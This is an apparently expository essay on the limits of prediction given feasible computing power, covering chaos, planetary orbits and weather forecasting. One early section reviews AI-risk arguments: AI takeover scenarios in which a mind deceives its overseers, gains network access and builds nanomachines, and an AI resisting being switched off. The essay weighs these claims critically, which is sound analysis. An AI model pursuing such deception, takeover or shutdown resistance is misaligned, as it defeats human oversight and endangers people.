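# How far large but feasible computing power can predict complex real-world systems

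## The question and the assumptions behind it

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and that could analyse all of it. To this intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) connects this picture with a common assumption about advanced AI, that if the world is that regular, a clever enough machine could exploit the regularity and excel at anything. Laplace's passage comes near the start of a book on probability, and he goes on to say that the human mind, despite its success in astronomy, will always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intellect.

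Nobody can build Laplace's intellect. A real predictor leaves most of the world unmeasured and measures the rest with limited precision. Its computers need power and time, and a forecast is useless if it arrives after the event. The useful question is therefore how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, a person's choices, a market or a war, given very large but finite computing power and the data that people or machines could really collect. Meteorologists, physicists, economists and psychologists can each answer part of it. The question matters to writers on AI risk because some scenarios in which an AI takes power from humanity seem to require a machine that can predict what people will do.

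Heninger and Johnson use "superintelligence" to mean something with arbitrarily great cognitive ability and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. This definition suits their purpose because any limit on such a system also applies to every weaker one. The word more often means a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. A system of this kind is subject to the same limits and may reach others much sooner.

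### Measuring foresight

*Skill* is how much more accurate a forecast is than a stated baseline, such as the historical average. Predicting that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even centuries ahead, shows no skill against that baseline, because the historical average already contains that information. One common formula for skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error, so a perfect forecast has a skill of 1 and a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0. The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast still beats the baseline. It depends on the quantity being forecast, so rainfall on one street has a different horizon from the average temperature of a continent.

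For events that either happen or do not, the standard measure of error is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance on Monday, when it rains, and a 30% chance on Tuesday, when it stays dry:

- Monday: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Tuesday: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.
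- Brier score: (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.05/0.25, or 0.8. Some studies use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, which doubles every score.

*Irreducible error* is the part of the error that no better reasoning could remove, given the obtainable information. Suppose ideal reasoning from all that information would give an event probability q, and a forecaster gives it probability p. The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Better reasoning can reduce the first term to zero but doesn't change the second, which is the irreducible error. If q is 0.7, an ideal reasoner expects a score of 0.21, while a forecaster who says 90% expects 0.25, the same as one who says 50%. New information, such as a leaked document or data from a new satellite,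 can change q and so lower the irreducible error, but a bigger computer working on the same information can't.

Most of the disagreement about superintelligent foresight should be about the size of that second term. A better mind could improve greatly on human forecasters if most of their error comes from the first term, but only a little if most of it comes from the second.

### How much computing power is feasible

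Feasible computing power here means what people could build and supply with electricity on Earth in the coming decades. It is usually measured in operations, each a single arithmetic step on two numbers. The largest AI training runs of 2026 probably take around 10²⁷ operations. Developers rarely publish the number, but electricity supply allows a rough check. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run roughly half a million AI chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running them for three months at a third of that speed would come to about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI projected that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by the end of the decade.

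Projections of computing power beyond 2030 are guesswork, but electricity sets a loose upper limit. The world generates roughly 10²⁰ joules a year, and current chips perform about 10¹² operations per joule. A predictor that used the entire supply for a year could therefore perform about 10³² operations, or 10³⁴ if chips became a hundred times more efficient. A range of 10²⁷ to 10³² operations is generous for anything people might build without reorganizing the whole economy around it.

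*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page by Heninger and Johnson for AI Impacts, collects estimates of the computing power needed to model one human brain. If a model at the level of whole neurons is enough, the estimates range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even at the top of that range, a budget of 10²⁹ operations would run one brain for thirty thousand years. If the model has to follow the random motion of molecules, it needs 10⁴³ operations per second, so simulating one second of one brain would take a hundred billion times the yearly budget of 10³² operations. No plausible improvement in hardware would make a molecularly accurate simulation of anything large feasible. Predicting large systems therefore requires coarse-grained models, which follow averages or larger units, and their accuracy depends on how much the detail they leave out affects the outcome.

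### What writers on AI risk have claimed

Critics most often have in mind *That Alien Message*, a May 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. In the story, a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 sees the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The first transmission lasts a month and a half and carries about four million bits. Humanity interprets it as a picture, guesses at the geometry behind it, and waits ten years for the next frame. By the third frame, physicists have a fair theory of how objects move in the senders' universe. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein made hopelessly inefficient use of evidence. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity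 as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, calls that last passage wrong or at least misleading. The passage is about inferring a general law from a little data, which is different from forecasting events. A mind that knew gravity perfectly could say how an apple falls without knowing which apple will fall next Tuesday. Yudkowsky also grants that inference has a theoretical limit. One additional bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and it gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. He replies that this limit is absurdly far above human performance, just as a supernova's power output is limited but enormous. This argument is strong for laws of physics, which are simple and leave traces everywhere.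 It is much weaker for a general's private intentions or the unmeasured air over an ocean, because what the predictor can observe may contain no bits correlated with them.

The second half of the story does involve foresight. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant an internet connection, and trick one of them into mixing vials that grow into nanomachines, all without the aliens suspecting anything. The story therefore gives readers some reason to imagine a mind that plans everything in advance. But the humans also keep watching, read the aliens' physics papers and learn from the aliens' experiments. They live through half a billion years in three alien days, which makes them about sixty billion times faster, so their advantage is mostly time to think between observations. Yudkowsky does not say how far such a mind could go, writing of superintelligences, "I don't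 trust my ability to set limits".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is more systematic. It lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including strategizing. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) paraphrases this as strategic planning, forecasting, and analysis that improves the chances of reaching distant goals. Bostrom also includes overcoming intelligent opposition, which is harder than forecasting a system that isn't working against the forecaster, such as the weather. He gives no figure for how far ahead the machine can predict. Instead, the standard is relative. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine could meet that standard by forecasting a few weeks ahead if everyone else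 could forecast only a few days ahead. In Bostrom's sample scenario, the AI does draw up a robust long-term plan before it acts, but a plan needs to be robust to surprises only if the planner can't foresee everything.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Their best-known point about forecasting is that people can easily predict some outcomes even when the path to them is hard to predict. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will end up, and a strong chess program will beat an amateur with moves the amateur cannot guess. They use this distinction to defend their confidence that humanity would lose to a superintelligence. It also applies to the machine's own predictions, since a system that could reliably bring about an outcome would have little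 need to know the path to it.

Other writers in the field require much less. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) builds its case on systems with "strategic awareness", which roughly means that they can answer, about as well as humans can, questions such as what would happen if they tried to stop people from switching them off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone proposing a scenario in which an AI adapts successfully to human resistance has to explain why the AI would have that ability. It adds that an error can have large consequences without any planning against people.

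The most extreme version of the claim has no known author. AI Impacts describes it as a story that one occasionally hears. In the story, an AI confined to a box says something to its operator, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends in nanofactories and the death of everyone. Heninger and Johnson call the argument ridiculous because something chaotic will break the chain at several points. A footnote reads "I have not found an example of this in writing", and they add that not many people's views depend on the argument. Refuting it therefore weakens Bostrom's case only slightly and Carlsmith's not at all.

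### The sceptical view

Sceptics hold that extra intelligence improves foresight less and less, so a machine vastly better than humans at calculation might be only slightly better at prediction. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) makes a strong form of this argument, saying that if the purpose of cognition is to predict and plan, and if exponential gains in knowledge extend prediction only in modest linear steps, then superintelligent machines may be "minimally, if at all" more capable than people. Heninger and Johnson argue more cautiously that performance has a low ceiling on particular tasks, including predicting some aspects of human behaviour. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether greater intelligence brings power, since an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice, and a supercomputer might stand in the same relation to humans.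 Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think that extra intelligence helps less with long-range goals than with short-range ones, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will ever forecast world events much better than trained people.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* slightly weakens the strong form of its own argument. It concedes that a machine able to see the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading, and that a chess player who finds a better move only one time in twenty, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. A slight edge in foresight can largely decide a contest if it applies often enough, so strict limits on prediction don't prove that power is also strictly limited.

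In his 2017 review *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that noise accumulates and that many predictions need exponentially more measurement the further ahead they reach, but observes that the existence of limits does not mean humans are near them. His evidence comes from research on human experts. People's mental simulations tend to stop at about three causal factors and six steps, apparently because working memory runs out, while computer models handle thousands of variables. A few more factors can also improve a prediction considerably. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, while less sophisticated experts named two of the three and fell back on ideology. The professor did not foresee that the government would be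 more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had said. Superforecasters, people with a measured record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, predicted better 300 days ahead than other participants did 100 days ahead, probably without considering vastly more factors.

Sotala concludes from this that a single plan covering every contingency is "surely impossible", but that an AI could still outdo people by adapting faster as events unfold, much as a chess expert beats a novice without working out the whole game in advance. The first conclusion is secure, but the second relies on analogy. Differences among humans show that greater intelligence helps within the human range, but they are weak evidence about what happens far outside it, and Sotala himself calls the size of an AI's predictive edge unclear. He also does not consider the other AI systems that defenders would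 have by then. Still, he improves the debate by asking how far people now fall below the limits of prediction, rather than whether those limits exist.

Four limits need measuring before anyone can say how far computing power can predict complex systems. First, small errors in the starting state grow, in some systems exponentially. Second, the calculation may require more computing power than any feasible computer can deliver. Third, the information needed for the prediction may never have been recorded, or may exist only in someone's head. Laplace assumed all three away. Fourth, people who learn of a forecast, or who suspect that someone is forecasting them, can change what they do. Laplace had no reason to consider this limit, because the intellect he imagined only observes.

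## How small errors grow until a forecast fails

Unlike Laplace's intellect, every real forecaster starts with a slightly wrong measurement of the present. How much this matters depends on how fast the error grows. If a navigator misjudges a ship's speed by 1%, the estimated position is off by 1 km after 100 km and 2 km after 200 km. In a chaotic system, the error multiplies instead. It might double in one hour and double again in the next.

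Chaos differs from randomness in that a given state always leads to the same future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes chaotic systems as deterministic in this sense, extremely sensitive to small differences, and never settling into a repeating pattern. A simple example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly. Each step stretches small differences, doubling them on average, and folds the results back into the same interval. Two starting numbers that differ by one part in a trillion give unrelated results after about 40 steps. Chaos requires the folding as well as the stretching. Compound interest also magnifies small differences, but it does so without folding and is easy to forecast.

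### The error-growth law

Let d be the gap between the true state of a system and the forecaster's estimate of it. While d is small, the gap widens at a rate proportional to its own size, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. In symbols, the rate of growth is d/τ, where τ is a constant with units of time. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially, so an initial error d₀ becomes

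d(t) = d₀ e^(t/τ).

The constant τ is the *Lyapunov time*, in which the error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Real systems stretch errors more at some moments than at others, so τ is an average. If D is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast fails at the time T when d₀ e^(T/τ) = D. Taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = τ ln(D/d₀).

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely always adds the same amount to the horizon T, about 2.3τ. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of one metre and measures to the nearest millimetre, the horizon is 6.9τ. Doubling the horizon requires measuring to a thousandth of a millimetre, and doubling it again requires measuring to a hundredth of the width of an atom. *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, concludes that the Lyapunov time largely determines the horizon, since the starting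 error and the tolerance have so little influence.

The same review calls the formula too naive for many realistic systems. The formula holds strictly only for tiny errors. For larger ones, *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* measures how long an error of a given size takes to grow by a fixed factor. The paper predicts that growth slows as errors get bigger, which makes the horizon longer than the simple formula gives. But if the smallest errors grow fastest, removing them gains less time than removing large ones. A flawed model also adds new errors at every step. Once those exceed the measurement error, better measurements hardly help.

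### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a calculation by Heninger (2023), a ball moves without friction on a flat table among three discs of radius R = 2 cm, with a gap of L = 5 cm between each pair. Nobody knows the ball's exact position, so we consider two possible paths that start parallel, a tiny distance d apart.

1. The paths hit the first disc at slightly different points, where the directions of its curved surface differ by an angle of at least d/R.
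2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so tilting the surface turns the outgoing path by twice the tilt. The two paths now diverge by at least 2d/R.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold per bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 240 million, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. One path could then hit the middle of a disc while the other misses it.

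Heninger's inputs are rough. He ignores any error in the ball's velocity, which would make the forecast fail sooner, and he chose the dimensions for illustration. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Bounces before the error reaches the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Heninger's values, with a tolerance of 2 cm | 12 |
| Starting error of a thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
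| Tolerance of 2 mm | 10 |
| Sixfold growth per bounce | 11 |
| Gap of 10 cm between discs | 8 |

With a starting error ten thousand times larger, the forecast still lasts half as many bounces. Doubling the gap shortens the forecast by four bounces because it changes the rate at which the error grows. Even a computer using the whole world's electricity supply would predict the same twelve bounces from the same measurement, because a cheap laptop can already calculate the ball's path to as many digits as anyone can measure.

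Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but for something as heavy as a pinball, the limit is much smaller than an atom. Heninger is therefore wrong to say that the principle makes an atom-sized starting error unavoidable. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated that the smallest uncertainty quantum mechanics allows in where one billiard ball strikes another is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, two million times smaller than an atom. An atom's width may still be a fair guess at how smooth anyone could make a steel ball. Reducing the starting error to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m would extend the forecast horizon only from 12 bounces to 21.

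### Fast chaos and slow chaos

Lyapunov times vary enormously between systems. The Lyapunov time is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds for the molecules in a cubic centimetre of argon gas at room temperature and 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion. For the inner planets, from Mercury to Mars, the usual estimate is 5 million years.

The astronomer Jacques Laskar obtained that estimate in 1989 with a coarse-grained model that averaged over the planets' positions and followed only the slow changes in the shape and tilt of their orbits. Following every planet around the Sun requires a time step of about half a day, because Mercury moves so fast. Laskar's equations had 153,824 terms but allowed steps of 500 years, so a computer of the time could cover 200 million years in a few hours. Laskar (2012) explains in *Is the Solar System stable?* that the error in a planet's position grows about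 tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 m in Earth's position becomes 150 m after 10 million years and 150 million km, the distance from Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Direct simulations later confirmed the Lyapunov time. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) found a spread of values with an average of 4.3 million years. On either estimate, the errors grow too slowly to matter for planning a space mission.

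Geologists run into this limit when they date ancient sediments by matching them to calculated changes in the eccentricity of Earth's orbit (how far the orbit departs from a circle). Errors grow in the same way when the calculation runs into the past, and by 2011 the best calculation was valid for about 50 million years. That was a *practical limit*, the horizon that people can reach with present data and models. An *intrinsic limit* is one that even near-perfect data and models could not pass.

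In *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta*, Laskar, Gastineau and colleagues (2011) put the intrinsic limit for predicting Earth's eccentricity at about 60 million years. They simulated the planets together with five large asteroids, then repeated the run with the planets shifted by 1.5 m and the asteroids by 15 m. The asteroids often pass close to one another, and each encounter magnifies small errors, so the Lyapunov time is only 28,900 years for Ceres and 14,282 years for Vesta. The asteroids slightly disturb the planets, in ways that no measurement of the planets could reveal in advance. When the team left out the asteroids' interactions, the limit rose to nearly 70 million years.

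According to Paris Observatory's *Strong chaos induced by Ceres and Vesta* (2011), cutting the error in the two asteroids' positions from 15 m to 1.5 mm would extend the prediction horizon for their own orbits from under 400,000 years to under 500,000, but would not extend the horizon for Earth's orbit at all. The limit of 60 million years for Earth's orbit also assumes that nothing outside the Solar System interferes. Kaib and Raymond (2024), in *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, found that the pull of passing stars shortens the horizon for Earth's past orbit by about 10%.

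Chaos in one part of a system does not always spoil forecasts of the rest. The orbits of Ceres and Vesta become unpredictable within half a million years, but they pull on Earth so weakly that its orbit remains predictable for about a hundred times as long. Anyone who shows that a component is chaotic still has to show how strongly it affects the outcome being forecast.

### What stays predictable after the horizon

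Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can often still predict how frequently something will happen. Applying the rule x → 4x(1 − x) repeatedly gives a result below 0.1 about 20% of the time from almost any starting number, but nobody who starts from a rounded number can predict whether the thousandth result will be below 0.1. Albrecht and Phillips calculated that quantum uncertainty makes a nitrogen molecule's path through air unpredictable within a single collision, which takes about a billionth of a second. Engineers can still predict the pressure in a tyre, because it depends on the average effect of a vast number of molecules. Coarse-grained models can therefore work despite chaos at a smaller scale.

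For the planets, such statistics extend the useful range of forecasts from tens of millions of years to billions. *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022) gives a probability of about 1% that Mercury's orbit will become very elongated, with an eccentricity above 0.7, in the next 5 billion years. Direct simulations and averaged models agree on this number, which couldn't have come from the historical record because it contains no such event. Computing power can therefore improve estimates of probabilities even when it can't improve predictions of positions. Chaos also doesn't necessarily disrupt orbits. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) reports a half-life for Mercury's orbit of 30 to 40 billion years, several thousand times the Lyapunov time.

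Statistical forecasts depend heavily on the model. In one simplified model, Mercury's orbit became unstable after only about a billion years. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) argues that the outer planets' orbits could become unstable while the dying Sun is still losing mass, if the Sun sheds that mass in large lumps. Astronomers had expected those orbits to stay stable until much later, when passing stars would disrupt them. More simulations of smooth mass loss would never have revealed the possibility of this earlier instability.

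Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics become hard to predict. In non-stationary chaos, the frequencies of outcomes change unpredictably. For example, if the 4 in 4x(1 − x) drops to 3.2, the results eventually alternate between two values. If that multiplier kept changing for unknown reasons, past frequencies would be a poor guide to future ones. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, and tiny differences at the start may decide which. For example, an iron pendulum swinging above three magnets can come to rest over any of them.

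Drifting statistics are a more serious problem for a forecaster than several stable patterns. When a system has several stable patterns, observers can often see which one it has settled into and use the statistics for that pattern. If the frequencies keep drifting, the forecaster has to keep relearning them, and old data become less useful. Some regularities still persist, such as how turbulent fluids distribute energy among large and small eddies. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find more of these regularities than people have, but they do not accept that it could recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

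### Whether atomic uncertainty sets a hard ceiling

Heninger and Johnson argue that foresight is limited because every forecast contains some error. Instruments have finite precision, theories are approximate, computers round their results, and outside forces interfere. Better work can reduce these errors, but heat and quantum mechanics leave some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Where chaos amplifies that uncertainty until it is large enough to see, no intelligence can forecast beyond that time. Since planning requires prediction, they argue, greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in such systems, so they expect a low ceiling on performance at some tasks.

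The argument shows that there is a limit to how far ahead we can predict, but not that the limit is near. Under the error-growth law, an atom-sized error in Earth's position would take about 210 million years to grow to the size of Earth's orbit. Asteroids and stars make the real limit much shorter, but it is still far too distant to affect anyone's plans.

The ceiling also applies only if small errors grow at every level from atoms up to the event being predicted. Many systems stop this growth at some level. A digital chip, for example, treats each voltage as either 0 or 1, which removes most small disturbances before they can affect the next step. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the brain has an intermediate level that does the same.

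Albrecht and Phillips trace one such chain for a coin toss. The random motion of molecules in nerve cells shifts the timing of a nerve signal by about a thousandth of a second. In their simplified model, this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails. They conclude that the result of a toss is plausibly a quantum event, but admit that they have probably left out significant factors. Even if they are right, the limit applies only to forecasts made before the hand moves, because high-speed footage of the coin leaving the hand already captures the effect of the nerve signal.

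Most of the systems people care about have not been shown to be chaotic on the relevant timescale, which is the bigger gap in the argument. Fluids, including the atmosphere, are the clearest cases of chaos, and Heninger and Johnson admit that messy systems are harder to prove chaotic. AI Impacts says only that traffic could be chaotic, that complicated food webs probably can be, and that markets seem likely to be to some extent. The slow flow of rock in Earth's mantle might be chaotic too, but its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years, so chaos would not limit forecasts of it over a human lifetime. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour in people at every scale, and calls the claim that humans are wholly unpredictable "clearly false".

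Chaos is hard to prove because a direct test needs two nearly identical starting states. An astronomer can create them by running a simulation twice with one planet moved by a metre, but nobody can rerun an economy with one price changed. Researchers with only a record of past prices can't easily tell chaos from outside shocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses hog futures to illustrate how hard it is to find the mechanism behind such a record.

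This objection weakens the claim that chaos limits foresight in human affairs, but it doesn't make those affairs predictable. Forecasters can fail to predict a market because they lack information or because traders react to one another, whether or not the market is mathematically chaotic. So anyone who claims that foresight has a low limit has to measure that limit, and anyone who claims that a superintelligence would foresee much further has to identify what it would foresee.

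*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* responds to such arguments by arguing that if the mere presence of chaos made planning hopeless, humans could not plan either. Like Sotala, it holds that what matters is how far people now are from the limits of prediction, and it adds that nobody has shown that little predictable structure is left to find. This is a good answer to the claim that chaos is a general barrier, but it hardly addresses Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim about particular tasks.

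AI Impacts concedes much of this. It expects intelligence to give some advantage even in chaotic systems, and doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Heninger adds that professional pinball players score mostly by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. His twelve-bounce limit therefore applies to forecasting an undisturbed ball and does not determine the highest possible score.

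## Weather as the best-measured case

Weather centres have checked their forecasts against the actual weather every day for decades, so meteorologists know better than forecasters in almost any other field how far ahead they can predict. Much of the evidence comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose global forecasts lead most international comparisons.

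### From observations to a forecast

A forecast starts with observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. They cover the atmosphere unevenly, so forecasters fill the gaps with their previous forecast. A computer takes that forecast's prediction for the present hour and corrects it with the new observations, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. Meteorologists call this *data assimilation*, and a typical system repeats it every 12 hours. In each cycle, the error from the last estimate grows, the model adds more error, and the new observations remove part of the total. Old observations soon lose their influence, and the meteorologist George Craig calculates that a forecast draws on four to five days of data on average.

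A model then calculates how the air will move from that starting state. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes ECMWF's main model, which divides the atmosphere into 137 layers of cells about 9 km wide. The model calculates the weather at more than 900 million points, in steps of 450 seconds. Most clouds are narrower than a cell, so the model uses approximate formulas for their average effect.

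Because the starting state is uncertain, ECMWF also runs the model from 50 slightly different starting states and calls the set of runs an *ensemble*. If rain falls in 30 of these runs, a forecaster can give it a 60% chance. In a well-tuned ensemble, the runs differ from one another about as much as the forecast differs from the real weather, so forecasters can tell in advance when to trust the forecast. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that these two differences match very well for large-scale pressure patterns, but that the runs differ too little in temperature about 1.5 km above the ground.

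### Three more days in thirty years

The standard test compares forecast and actual maps of high and low pressure about 5 km up. Meteorologists subtract the seasonal average from both, then correlate what remains. A perfect forecast has a correlation of 1, and a forecast usually counts as useful while the correlation is above 0.6. This threshold is close to the forecast horizon as defined earlier, because a single forecast that varies as much as the real weather has a smaller squared error than the historical average only while the correlation exceeds 0.5. By this test, Zhang and colleagues put ECMWF's horizon at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier.

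Forecast skill rose more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The share of temperature forecasts with large errors has fallen from about 7% to 3% in twenty years, and the average error in a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead has reached a record low of just under 150 km. However, Haiden and colleagues see no clear recent increase in how long a single forecast's correlation stays above 0.8. Year-to-year swings in the weather partly hide any trend, and single forecasts have improved less than ensembles.

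### Why the horizon may be finite

Under the constant-rate error law, better data always extends the forecast, so there is no fixed limit to how far ahead it could reach. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might have such a limit. He proposed that in some fluids, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a fixed time, and that reducing the initial error cannot lengthen this time. In Physics Today, the physicist Tim Palmer calls this the "real butterfly effect". Lorenz's more famous 1963 model is also chaotic, but its equations do not describe how motions of different sizes interact, and his 1969 argument depends on that interaction.

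The atmosphere contains eddies of every size, from storms thousands of kilometres across to swirls of a few millimetres. An eddy's *turnover time* is its size divided by the speed of its winds, or roughly how long it takes to rotate. Suppose an error affects only the eddies of one size. Within about one turnover time, it spreads to eddies twice as large. In ordinary turbulence, wind speed grows as the cube root of an eddy's size L, so turnover time grows as L^(2/3), and halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the largest eddies have a turnover time τ, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches them after

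T = τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ.

The error has to double in size infinitely many times, but the early doublings happen so fast that the total time is finite.

With round numbers of 4,000 km for the largest eddies and 10 metres per second for their winds, τ is 4.6 days and the horizon is 12.5 days. Now suppose that forecasters could measure every large eddy perfectly, so that errors started only in eddies below a certain size. The horizon would depend on that size and on how turnover time varies:

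| Errors start in eddies of | Horizon if smaller eddies turn faster | Horizon if all eddies take equally long |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 9.4 days | 14 days |
| 60 km | 11.7 days | 28 days |
| 8 km | 12.3 days | 42 days |
| 1 km | 12.5 days | 56 days |

The last column follows the constant-rate law, so each eightfold improvement adds another two weeks to the forecast. In Lorenz's case, all scales below 60 km together add less than one day.

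The real atmosphere has some of both. According to Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, wind energy follows the pattern Lorenz assumed only in eddies smaller than about 400 km. Larger eddies follow a steeper pattern, for which theory gives roughly equal turnover times. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes this mismatch as the main objection to the 1969 model, which used equations for two-dimensional flow but assumed Lorenz's pattern even at the scale of whole weather systems. The objection weakens his numbers more than his conclusion that the horizon is finite. If tiny errors reach 400 km in a finite time, they need only three or four more doublings in size to reach the scale of the largest storms.

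In detailed simulations, tiny differences grow fastest where water vapour condenses in rain clouds and thunderstorms, and they completely rearrange the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air and outflow from the cloud tops then carry the differences outwards. Finally, the differences grow within large weather systems and reach the scale of the planet after about two weeks.

### How far today's forecasts are from the limit

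Meteorologists run a model twice from almost the same state and time how long the two runs stay alike. Zhang and colleagues did this with ECMWF's 9 km model from six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten 20-day runs whose starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty at the time, and ten whose starting states differed by a tenth of that. Runs in the first group differed from each other as much as randomly chosen weather states after 10 to 12 days, and runs in the second after 14 to 15. The correlation between the runs and the actual weather fell to 0.6 after about 10 days in the first group and 13 to 15 days in the second.

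The team therefore put the practical limit for weather outside the tropics at about 10 days and the intrinsic limit at about two weeks. Halving the error in the starting state would add roughly two days. Even with a nearly perfect starting state, the limit is less than three days for features under 200 km across and less than ten days for those under 1,000 km.

To estimate what even better data would bring, they fitted an equation to the growth of the error ε, measured as a fraction of its maximum:

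dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε).

Here a is the growth rate of errors within large weather systems, and b is the rate at which thunderstorms and other small processes add error to them. If b were zero, small errors would grow exponentially at rate a. If b is positive, even a forecast with a perfect start acquires an error, which reaches a small level ε after a time of (1/a) ln(1 + aε/b). With the team's fitted values, cutting the starting error to a ten-billionth of its maximum would extend the forecast by only hours or minutes. This extrapolation is the weakest step in the study, because none of the runs started with so small an error and any positive b guarantees a finite horizon. The team also assumed in all the runs that the model is a perfect copy of the atmosphere. A single pair of runs with an American model on a 3 km grid gave similar error growth, which is some reassurance. The team thinks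 that finer models will probably show faster growth, which would make the two-week estimate too optimistic.

Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, tested much smaller errors, using a coarser 40 km model and 12 start dates spread over a year. They reduced the starting uncertainty in stages to 0.1% of its present size. Forecasters could gain at most four to five days, because the rapid growth of small errors became the main limit once about 90% of today's uncertainty was gone. The model couldn't simulate individual thunderstorms, so it represented them with a partly random formula. A formula without the randomness made the forecast horizon 5 to 10% longer when the starting error was tiny, so the exact limit depends somewhat on how a model handles clouds.

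Present forecasts fail mostly because forecasters slightly misjudge the large-scale state of the atmosphere at the start. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that such errors often matter more than those that grow from the smallest scales. The butterfly effect would become the main obstacle only if estimates of the starting state became about ten times more accurate.

Two weeks is only a typical figure. In other experiments, with models fine enough to simulate thunderstorms, the limit was about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging the runs of an ensemble removes much of the unpredictable detail, and one study found skill in ensemble forecasts up to about 23 days ahead.

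### What machine learning has changed

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather, which ECMWF has reconstructed by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its state at one moment. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point extends the forecast to days or weeks.

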